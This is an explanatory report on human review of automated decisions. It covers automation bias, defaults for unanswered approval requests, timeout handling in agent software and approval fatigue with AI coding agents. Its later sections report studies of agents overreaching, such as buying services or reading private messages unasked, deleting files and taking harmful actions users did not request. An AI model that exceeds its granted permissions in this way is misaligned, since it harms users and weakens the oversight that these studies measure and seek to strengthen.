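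Some of this increase may not be automation bias. People in a hurry make more mistakes of their own, as the scores without AI show, and some will pick the same second-best medicine as the AI by coincidence. But the increase was smaller among people who answered before seeing the advice, even though they had timers too, which suggests that seeing the advice first contributed to it.

The result supports asking the caseworker to examine the payslip before she sees the proposed stop, especially when she is busy. But under time pressure, participants who answered before seeing the advice took 55 seconds per puzzle, about a third longer than the 41 seconds taken when the advice came first. An office that adopts this design without more staff will have a longer queue and more pressure to hurry.

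An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 participants, gave a weaker result. Each person worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. Those who saw the advice first followed 56% of flawed recommendations with timers and 51% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference was probably small because people kept working quickly in the untimed shift that followed a timed one. Caseworkers might likewise keep skimming files after a backlog has cleared, but the experiment lasted only 20 minutes, so it can't show how long the habit would last.

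### Pathologists with ten seconds

Unlike the alien puzzles, which were new to everyone, the task in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) came from the participants' own profession. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, repeated the task with estimates from a real AI system. In each round, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

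The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test. They recorded automation bias when an expert's estimate was correct alone but fell on the wrong side in the second round, as the AI's did. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, about 7% each.

When it did happen, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers also measured how far experts moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant increase.

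The countdown made the experts rely on the AI slightly more, but it didn't visibly increase the number of times the AI led them to cross the 25% line. Nineteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate increase. The 7% is not the share of AI mistakes that experts accepted, because the 280 estimates include images the AI got right. Some experts may also have changed their minds for reasons other than the AI, since no group repeated the task without it.

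The AI still helped overall. Without it, the experts' estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 13.6 points with no countdown and 15.3 with one. With the AI, the average errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel time pressure because they have many cases, and a ten-second countdown may not reproduce that pressure. Most experiments on this subject have the same limitation.

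### Why the experiments disagree

*Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring people's reliance on AI, calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance "robust", but Rosbach and colleagues describe it as mixed. They cite *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), by Rice and others, in which people in a hurry depended more on an automated aid. They also cite work by Rieger and Manzey as showing the opposite.

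Rice, Keller and colleagues followed up the 2008 paper with *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), in which participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an aid. Those with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. This explains why the title of the 2008 paper describes time pressure as producing gains, while other researchers treat the same dependence as a danger. According to Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with enough time had tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. In their own experiment, hurrying helped less when the targets were easy to find.

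Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found no such gains. Their participants searched X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, some without help and others with an aid of high or low reliability. When the advice came before people inspected the image, time pressure hurt performance with or without the aid, but when the advice came afterwards, time pressure hurt only the people without one.

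A third luggage experiment suggests some reasons for the difference. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds per image, with an aid that was right 85% of the time. Accuracy was 83.7% with five seconds and 90.4% with ten, and people did not rely on the aid more when they had less time. The researchers note that the earlier studies put people under much stronger time pressure, which may have left them little choice but to follow the aid. The task was also fairly easy. People were right 88.3% of the time without the aid and 86.3% with it, so they had good reason not to rely on it.

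Whether people see the AI's advice before or after forming their own answer probably matters too. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people treat an AI's recommendation as an anchor, or starting point, and adjust less from it when they are in a hurry. On this account, hurried people stay close to the advice if they see it first, but may stay close to their own answer if they formed that first. This fits an experiment by Cao and others, described in the same paper, in which people who had less time to reconsider their answer after seeing the AI's advice usually relied on the advice less. Anchoring doesn't fully explain Rieger and Manzey's first luggage experiment, in which people saw advice from a highly reliable aid before they looked at the image and still did worse under time pressure. If they had stayed with the aid's answer, a shorter time limit should have made little difference.

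Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time alone, and her system is right 95% of the time. If time pressure leads her to approve everything, her accuracy rises to 95%, but her catch rate, the share of the system's mistakes she catches, falls to zero. The same behaviour would therefore count as an improvement in a study of accuracy and as a harm in a study of automation bias. The catch rate is the more useful measure for an organisation that pays for human review to catch the system's mistakes, since the system alone would be just as accurate as a reviewer who approves everything.

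Hurrying made unaided judgment worse across the experiments. Scores fell among participants who treated aliens without AI, pathologists who worked alone and luggage screeners who had no aid. A hurried reviewer is therefore a weaker check on the system, even if she trusts it no more than she would with more time.

Better explanations may not make up for a short deadline. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about managing uncrewed vehicles. People with less time were worse at telling good advice from bad, and showing them more about the basis of the advice did not compensate.

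### Setting a minimum review time

None of these experiments supports a minimum review time for a benefits file or a bank transfer. The tasks were small, so the time limits ranged from a few seconds to a minute. An organisation has to measure how long its own cases take.

The benefits office could ask one group of caseworkers to decide past files whose correct outcome it knows, including some with back pay, without a deadline. It could then give a second group the same files with five minutes for each. If the second group misses many more of the mistakes, five minutes is too short. If both groups miss the same ones, the caseworkers probably don't know the rule on back pay, and more time won't help. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each additional minute of review catches fewer errors than the last, and some errors remain however long the reviewer looks.

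The office should use the result to plan staffing and set review windows. It could also lock the "approve" button for the first few minutes, but a caseworker can wait for the button without reading anything. It would be more useful to treat very short review times as a warning that something has gone wrong. A countdown on the caseworker's screen is probably a bad idea, because in the alien experiment even a timer with no penalty made people follow flawed advice more often. The system can instead sort the queue so that she knows which file to open next.

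The minimum should also determine how late a review can begin. If a caseworker opens a file ten minutes before its window closes and finds she has to ring the employer, she should be able to extend the window, as long as it still closes before the payment run. If the payment run is too close for that, the office should record the request as unanswered, which is more accurate than an approval she gave because she ran out of time.

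The same applies to the bank when it gets 48 cases an hour. If its reviewers need an average of six minutes to catch the system's mistakes, the bank shouldn't cut their time to five minutes to meet its deadline. It can hire a sixth reviewer, hold fewer transfers, or keep five reviewers and accept that about one case in twenty will expire unread. The last option is reasonable only if the bank has chosen a safe default for those cases.

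## What happens when nobody responds

The bank and the benefits office both have to choose a default for requests that expire unanswered.

### Four defaults on silence

If nobody responds, the system can block the action it proposed, go ahead with it, pass the request to another reviewer, or take a smaller step that the office can easily undo. The effect of each option on the claimant depends on what the system proposed.

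| Default on silence | System proposes to stop a payment | System proposes to grant a new claim |
|---|---|---|
| Block (silence as non-approval) | The claimant gets her money | The applicant gets nothing |
| Go ahead | The claimant gets nothing | The applicant gets her money |
| Pass to another reviewer | A second caseworker decides, if she answers | A second caseworker decides, if she answers |
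| Take a reversible interim step | The office pays, and writes to ask for a payslip | The office pays a small advance |

Escalation, or passing a request to another reviewer, works only if that reviewer has enough time left. Suppose Friday's payments run before the office opens. If the first reviewer's deadline is nine on Wednesday morning, a second caseworker has eight staffed hours that day and nine on Thursday, which is enough to notice the request, read the file and wait eight hours for the employer to call back. If the deadline is nine on Thursday morning, she has only eight hours, and waiting for the employer would use all of them.

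Like the first reviewer, the second shouldn't be overloaded. If 180 requests expire on Wednesday morning and all go to one team leader, she will have to skim them or let them expire again. She may not answer either, so the office still needs a default for requests that no reviewer answers.

An interim step needs a time limit. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for two hours instead of rejecting it, but if the hold lasts until somebody reads the case, the bank has in effect blocked the transfer.

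### How software handles a timeout

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes guidance for developers building AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions such as deleting records. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* tells developers to set a time limit on requests for human approval. When the limit expires, the software can notify a second reviewer, escalate to management or fall back on a safe action, "typically blocking the operation". AWS warns that without a time limit, the agent stalls indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. A stalled request also blocks the action, but it may not alert anyone that it still needs an answer.

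Other companies' sample programs also block the action. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* (2026) shows an agent that pauses before risky actions and cancels them if nobody responds within five minutes, a default the developer can change. In *Building AI Agents That Wait For Humans*, Sattiraju (2026) uses Microsoft's Agent Framework to build an assistant that diagnoses computer failures at night and waits for an engineer to approve the repair. If no engineer responds within 72 hours, the program ends with the status "expired" and repairs nothing.

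In Sattiraju's example, the computer may still be broken three days later, and the timeout code doesn't notify anyone that the request has expired. A company using this design would need to add an alert, and probably a much shorter wait for urgent failures.

A program can also go ahead by accident when nobody responds. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* gives sample code that allows seven days for approving an expense. One version stops with an error if no answer has arrived. A simpler version on the same page lacks this check and processes the expense as its next step. If an expired request produces an empty answer, as the first version assumes, the simpler version would process an expense that nobody approved.

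What happens when nobody responds depends on how the software reports a timeout. According to *Workflow steps and waits*, Cloudflare's basic waiting function raises an error, which would stop the program unless the developer had set it to continue. Upstash's equivalent function returns a timeout message and lets the program continue, so the developer has to check for that message. Another Cloudflare example is safer because it labels an image only if the answer contains an approval, so an empty answer has the same effect as a rejection.

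An office that buys such software should send a test request, leave it unanswered, and check whether the escalation works. Cloudflare's sample schedules a reminder after four hours and an escalation to a manager after 24 hours, but both only write a line in a log until a developer adds the real message. In the version that checks for a timeout, the program reports that it is "escalating to manager" and then stops, which would leave the manager with no open request to approve.

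### The case for silence as non-approval

If a system goes ahead unless someone objects before a deadline, its actions are most likely to go unreviewed when reviewers are most overloaded. Suppose 180 of the benefits office's 300 weekly requests expire unread, and one in ten of those is wrong. With a veto window, the office would stop 18 claimants' payments by mistake without any caseworker having seen the files.

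The busiest weeks may also be the ones with the most mistakes. Suppose a software update makes the system misread one large employer's reports and propose 200 extra stops. The fault lengthens the queue and raises the share of proposals that are wrong. If an unanswered request counts as not approved, the stops that nobody reads don't take effect, and the backlog gives the office a chance to notice the fault.

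The default also affects whether managers have a reason to hire more caseworkers. If unanswered stops go ahead, understaffing harms claimants and may even save the office money. If they lapse, the office may keep overpaying people, so it loses money itself and has a reason to hire.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides for programmers, states that a program should never treat an unavailable operator as having given permission. There is also a legal reason for this, because under the ICO's draft guidance, a stop that takes effect when nobody has opened the request is a solely automated decision.

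### Comparing the costs

Silence as non-approval is a good starting point, but going ahead sometimes does less harm. To compare the two defaults, the office needs three quantities:

- p is the chance that an unanswered proposal is wrong
- H is the harm of carrying out a wrong proposal
- D is the cost of withholding a right one

If the system goes ahead on silence, only the wrong proposals do harm, so the average cost is p × H. If it blocks, only the right proposals cost anything, so the average is (1 − p) × D. Going ahead therefore costs less only if:

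p × H < (1 − p) × D

Suppose 5% of unanswered proposals are wrong and withholding a correct one causes a loss of 2, in any unit that H and D share.

| Unanswered proposal | H | Average cost of going ahead | Average cost of blocking | Cheaper default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a payment | 100 | 5 | 1.9 | Block |
| Write to ask for a payslip | 10 | 0.5 | 1.9 | Go ahead |

The office only needs to estimate the ratio of H to D. With p at 5%, going ahead does less expected harm than blocking if a wrong action is less than 19 times as harmful as withholding a right one (0.95 divided by 0.05). An office that thinks a wrongful stop is about 50 times as bad as a week's overpayment can block the action without working out whether the true figure is 40 or 60, since both are above 19.

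The system can use the same method to decide whether to escalate. Suppose passing a proposed stop to the second caseworker costs 0.5 in staff time, and she answers half of these requests in time, always correctly. The system blocks the rest, at an average cost of 1.9 each. Escalating then costs 1.45 per request on average, compared with 1.9 for blocking every request immediately. If she answers only one in five, the average rises to about 2.0, and the office would do better to block immediately.

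### Estimating the chance of a mistake

p must be estimated from unanswered requests, because these may differ from answered ones. Caseworkers sometimes leave confusing files until last, and these are more likely to contain something the system has misread.

Suppose 15 of 300 proposals are wrong, or 5%. Caseworkers respond to 240 proposals, six of which are wrong, and the other 60 expire unanswered, nine of which are wrong. The error rate among unanswered proposals is therefore 15%. If the harm from carrying out a wrong proposal (H) is 20 and the harm from blocking a correct one (D) is 2, the overall 5% rate makes going ahead look better, with an expected harm of 1 per proposal compared with 1.9 for blocking. At the 15% rate, which is the right one to use for unanswered proposals, the expected harm is 3 for going ahead and 1.7 for blocking.

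Unanswered requests don't always contain more mistakes than average. If they expired because one caseworker was ill and the office had assigned files at random, her files should contain about as many mistakes as anyone else's. The office can check by taking a random sample of expired requests and having someone work out the right answer to each without a deadline. The sample has to be fairly large, because a small one can miss rare mistakes.

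The rule also relies on averages, which can change suddenly. In the week when the software update misreads the employer's reports, p may be far higher than in last month's sample. If an office lets any action go ahead when nobody responds, it should limit how many go ahead this way each day. For example, the system could send up to ten unreviewed letters, then stop and alert a manager.

### When somebody is waiting for a yes

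Blocking a proposal can harm somebody who is waiting for a benefit or treatment, even though it feels cautious. Take an applicant with no other income whose claim the system proposes to grant. If silence counts as non-approval, she could be left without money because a caseworker was ill. Suppose the chance of a mistake is again 5%. Score the harm of a wrong payment at 10, because the office can recover most of it, and the harm of wrongly leaving her without money at 50. The average harm is then 0.5 from going ahead and 47.5 from blocking.

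Waiting also harms the applicant more over time. The applicant may manage on savings for a week but not for a month. The office could therefore withhold the payment when the first deadline passes, and pay an advance if nobody has answered by the next payment date.

In medicine, the right default can differ between two steps in the same patient's care. Suppose hospital software detects a possible stroke and proposes moving the patient's scan to the front of a radiologist's queue. If the software is wrong, other patients wait a few minutes longer, so the hospital should probably let it reorder the queue without approval. If the software proposes a clot-dissolving drug, a mistake could cause serious bleeding, while withholding the right treatment could leave the patient disabled.

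For the drug, both H and D are large. The cost rule can still identify the less harmful default, but either default would be dangerous, so the hospital should focus on having a doctor available to answer, with another on call if the first doesn't.

### Approval and veto in experiments

The cost rule treats the quality of review as fixed, but people may review differently when the system needs their approval than when it only gives them a chance to object. Researchers have studied this in aviation and drone control, where they often call prior approval "management by consent" and a veto window "management by exception".

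Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied only approval. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control clearances. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the clearance had incompatible goals or because the cockpit automation carried it out inappropriately. Pilots often missed the conflict and so let the proposed action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

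*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives the example of flight computers that delete the altitude limits for the descent when a pilot selects a different runway. The designers assumed the new runway would usually mean landing in the opposite direction, but sometimes it runs parallel to the old one and the limits still apply. Pilots tend to check the change they expect, so they often miss the deletion.

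A caseworker could make the same mistake if approving a stop also cancelled the claimant's housing supplement. The approval screen should therefore list everything that will change. Olson and Sarter's results show that prior approval can fail even with trained professionals, but their study had no veto group, so it doesn't show whether a veto would have worked better or worse.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared approval with veto in 2002, in a study where people controlled up to four simulated drones. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that approval produced the best performance and situational awareness, but that a follow-up study found no difference. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, suggest that approval did well in the original study because manual control did nothing to reduce people's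 workload, while the veto left them too far removed from the decisions.

Cummings and Mitchell then ran their own experiment with 12 participants, three in each of four conditions. Each participant supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. In the veto condition, the software armed and fired the weapons after giving the participant up to 30 seconds to stop it. In the other three conditions, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves, using a text table, a coloured timeline, or a timeline with scheduling suggestions.

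Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by chat message, and participants had to notice the message and prevent the attack. Participants with a veto hit more cancelled targets than those with either timeline, which Cummings and Mitchell interpret as a possible sign of automation bias. But participants with the text table also hit more than the timeline groups, and they had no automatic firing to defer to. There were only eight wrong strikes in the experiment, seven of them in the busier sessions, and the differences between the conditions were not statistically significant.

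In the busier sessions, the lowest overall scores came from people who received scheduling suggestions, not from the veto group. Cummings and Mitchell compare the scheduling condition to management by consent. The comparison is loose, because these participants weren't approving actions that the software would then carry out. They also spent much of their effort requesting delays to avoid predicted busy periods. Their poor scores are therefore weak evidence against prior approval.

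A veto also makes reviewers choose when to object. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods explored this choice with controllers, pilots and dispatchers. They used a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose more of their own paths and controllers would manage exceptions. A controller who intervenes early may disrupt a flight that would have been safe, but one who waits may have too little time to help.

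The benefits caseworker would face a similar choice. She might suspect on Monday that the claimant received back pay, but the employer won't answer until Thursday. If the veto window closes on Wednesday, she must either object on a suspicion or let the benefits stop. Under prior approval, she can wait for the answer, and the claimant keeps her benefits if it comes too late.

These studies provide only weak evidence that people are more careful when they must approve a decision than when they can veto it. They also don't test the main practical difference, which is what happens when nobody responds, because the participants were at their controls throughout. If a caseworker is off sick, a claimant's payments continue when stopping them requires prior approval and silence counts as non-approval, but a veto window would expire and the payments would stop.

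### Laws that give silence a meaning

Legislators have also had to decide what happens when an authority doesn't respond, and they have sometimes chosen approval. The EU's Services Directive of 2006 covers many of the permits that businesses need to offer services. An authority must set and publish a deadline for its decision in advance, and may extend it once if the case is complex. Under Article 13(4), if the authority hasn't responded by the original or extended deadline, the permit is considered granted. Member states can make different arrangements where an overriding public interest justifies them, including the legitimate interests of third parties.

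Tacit approval fits a business that has supplied all its documents and can't open until the authority answers. The business bears the cost of the delay, but the authority controls the staffing, so this default gives the authority a reason to decide on time. The exception lets a country require an explicit answer where a wrongly granted permit could put neighbours at risk.

Under the EU's rules for ETIAS, its travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, silence also counts as a favourable reply. Software compares each application with security and migration databases. If another country supplied the data behind a match, officials consult that country. Under Article 28 of the ETIAS Regulation, it has 60 hours to reply, and a failure to reply counts as a positive opinion.

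A consulted country that doesn't respond loses its chance to object, but the visitor doesn't automatically receive permission to travel, because the country responsible for the application still has to assess it. This is a much weaker form of tacit approval than the one in the Services Directive. Even so, a country that never opened the request is treated the same as one that examined it and had no objection, although the country that never opened it may know the most about the match.

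The AI Act takes a third approach to police use of live remote biometric identification in public places, such as scanning a crowd for a suspect's face. Under Article 5(3), police normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In a justified emergency they may start without it, but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

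Under Article 26(10), police who search recorded material for a person suspected or convicted of a crime must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The rule exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, police must stop the search and delete the personal data connected with it. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, including this article, to December 2027.

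Both articles set a deadline for the police to request authorisation, but neither sets one for the authority to answer. They require the use to stop after a refusal but don't cover what happens if the authority doesn't answer. Because the Act requires authorisation, silence can hardly count as permission, but a police force could argue that it may continue until it receives a refusal. National rules could close this gap by requiring police to stop if they have no answer after a fixed period.

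### When the claimant's silence counts against her

In these laws, an official body is silent. Two government systems instead counted the silence of the people they were investigating against them.

When Australia's Robodebt scheme found a mismatch in people's income data, it asked them to confirm or correct their income. If they didn't respond, the scheme could divide their annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Her average would be A$500 a fortnight, so the calculation would show undeclared income in months when she earned nothing.

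The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Using averaged income when people didn't reply was especially harmful because the average could be wrong even if the tax data was correct. To correct it, people often had to find payslips from years earlier, and those who had moved might not have received the letter.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the MiDAS system in 2013 to detect fraudulent claims. The system sent suspected claimants a questionnaire and could automatically find them guilty of fraud if they didn't reply within ten days. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming benefits.

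The agency reviewed its fraud findings in 2017 and concluded that about 85% of some 40,000 fully automated ones were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference in error rates doesn't measure the benefit of human review. But the staff's involvement gave little protection, since 44% of those findings were still wrong.

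A missing reply is evidence of fraud only if guilty people are less likely to reply than innocent ones. If 30% of both groups fail to reply, a missing reply doesn't make guilt any more likely. When letters go to old addresses, many people in both groups won't know they were asked to reply.

The same problem could affect the benefits office if no caseworker answers in time and the office writes to the claimant to ask for a payslip. The letter is a harmless interim step only if the office also chooses a safe default in case she doesn't reply. That default should be to return the file to a caseworker and keep paying her until somebody has examined it.

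### Late approvals and changed facts

Reviewers sometimes answer after the deadline, or approve an action that the system doesn't carry out until days later. If a caseworker approves stopping a payment on Wednesday and the employer corrects its report on Thursday, payment software that checks only for an approval will still stop the payment on Friday.

UT Austin's slides recommend tying each approval to one exact action. The program computes a digest of the action's details, a short code that changes if any of them change. It stores the code with the approval and recalculates it before acting. In the slides, an approval expires after 15 minutes and works only once. The program then rechecks the relevant facts, and if any have changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

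A 15-minute limit would be useless in an office that approves stops on Wednesday and runs payments on Friday. The office should rely on the recheck instead. Just before it stops a payment, the system should confirm that:

- the approval matches a request that is still valid
- the claimant, amount and payment date are the ones the caseworker saw
- the earnings figures and the documents she relied on haven't changed
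- nobody has already used the approval for another stop

Temporal's sample covers part of the first check by giving each request an identifier and ignoring any answer whose identifier doesn't match the pending request. If Monday's request expires and the system raises a new one on Thursday with different figures, a caseworker who clicks "approve" in Monday's email can't approve Thursday's request by mistake. But the identifier stays the same if the employer changes its report while a request is open, so the system also needs to check the facts.

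The recheck shouldn't cancel an approval for every small change. If a new phone number on the claimant's file triggers another request, caseworkers will soon have many pointless approvals. A new earnings report, a new payslip or a change to the rule on back pay should require another review. If the system can't complete the recheck because the employer's database is offline, it should leave the payment in place.

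Late approvals and late rejections need different treatment. If the caseworker approves a payment stop after the window has closed, the system should show her that the request has expired and raise a new one if the stop still makes sense. If she rejects a stop that has already taken effect, the office shouldn't discard her answer for being late. The claimant should have been paid, so the rejection should trigger immediate payment of the arrears.

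## Repeated approval requests from AI agents

Someone who supervises an AI agent may answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day about small steps in a single task, whereas a caseworker who approves a stop makes one complete decision about one claimant.

Suppose the benefits office asks a programmer to add the missing field for back pay, and she gives the job to a coding agent, which writes and runs software on her computer. The agent asks her permission to install a package, run some tests, change a settings file and run the tests again. Its 64th request, which looks much like the 63 harmless ones before it, is to delete a table of old test records. The agent has confused the test database with the live one, so if she approves, the office will lose its claimants' payslips.

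The programmer has more reason than the caseworker to approve without reading. The agent waits for each answer, so every check delays her work. Individual steps are hard to judge unless she remembers the earlier ones. Since nearly all the requests are harmless, approving them quickly almost always turns out fine. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests, whereas automation bias can affect a person's first decision.

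### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested whether people notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm.

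The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that allows or blocks each action, and it blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the remaining numbers in the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
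|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added very little to the automated check. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of those. A company that used both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Some may have arrived with the habit of clicking "approve", and others may not have understood the command.

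Fatigue may not explain all of the fall. Only people with long sessions could see a dangerous command after 50 prompts, and they may have differed from the others. For example, someone who approves everything gets through prompts faster, so is more likely to reach 50.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in the result. It made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and it advertises that business customers who use the mode produce about 25% more finished code changes. The testers worked in an environment Anthropic set up for the study, not on their own projects. A programmer who could lose her own office's records has more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

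Finally, the experiment tested only whether auto mode blocked dangerous commands. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without the rate at which auto mode blocks harmless ones.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve commands without reading them, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. The approval rate can't show whether users read the commands. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, and so would someone who rejected one in a thousand at random. The experiment is better evidence because Anthropic knew which command people should have rejected.

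Users behave differently when the agent first shows them a plan of the steps it intends to take, and they reject 39% of these plans. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another design rather than because they have spotted a danger.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts switched off. A company that counts only the answers to its prompts will therefore miss the users the prompts have annoyed most.

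Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, though, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

### Rules written in advance

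If people pay little attention to the 64th request, they could instead set the agent's permissions before it starts work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach with 113 Americans who did not work in software.

Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the participant had assigned. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

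One group approved or rejected every action. For a second group, an automated check allowed eight actions and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

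| Who decided | Participants | Requests per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An automated check, which asked about ten actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automated check, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

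The rules protected people poorly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which sent most actions back to them for a decision. They approved 133 of the 199 cases of overreach they saw (67%), whereas people who had to decide on every action approved only 40% of the same kinds of request. "Allow" rules let through another 15 cases, bringing the total that went ahead in the group with rules to 148.

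It isn't clear why people with rules approved more. Those who chose "never" for a category saw no requests in it, so the people who did see them may already have been more permissive. That can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of all overreach in the group with rules went ahead, even counting everything that "never" rules blocked. Participants may have assumed that any request that got past their rules was probably acceptable, but Yan didn't test this.

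Some of these approvals contradicted what people had said they wanted. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions. They later received 56 requests for actions they had said the agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

Yan's experiment also had limits, as it took participants only about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. Yan added extra participants only to the group with rules, so assignment wasn't fully random, although the result was similar among those whom the software had assigned at random. Approving overreach also isn't always a mistake. A traveller may be glad of a lounge pass she didn't ask for, whereas nobody wants the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The 59.6% and 13.6% figures therefore don't show that Yan's participants were more careful than Anthropic's testers.

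Participants reported feeling equally in control under all three designs, but the amount of overreach they blocked differed considerably. Asking staff whether they feel in control of an agent may therefore tell an organisation little about how much control they have.

### Commands that hide their consequences

The programmer might approve the 64th request even if she reads it, because the prompt may show only a command and the name of a table. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents that misused their access to files. They found that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to the misuse in 105 reports. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically because it showed the command but not which files the command would change. People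 are more likely to post about an agent's mistakes than about uneventful use, so these numbers can't show how often such problems occur.

Better approval prompts can help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send the auditor a file containing the full invoices.

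| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

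The volunteers who saw the summary approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as those who saw the short description. Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. The summary's advantage over the full log could be due to chance, since only 20 people saw each kind of prompt.

Because of the extra care, a person who answers a hundred requests a day at the volunteers' speeds would spend 55 minutes on them with the summary, compared with 27 minutes with the short description. Half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were unsafe, so a programmer whose agent is nearly always right might read the summary less carefully than they did.

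### Pressure to deliver

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people who work with coding agents how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

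Deadlines made this worse. One interviewee, describing a three-hour deadline, said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using a faster tool. A clearer approval prompt would do little for either of them, because their problem is a lack of time.

About three quarters of the practitioners said they still check more carefully when an agent asks to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. They were describing their own habits and may have overstated their care, and the researchers recruited them mainly through professional contacts and online communities.

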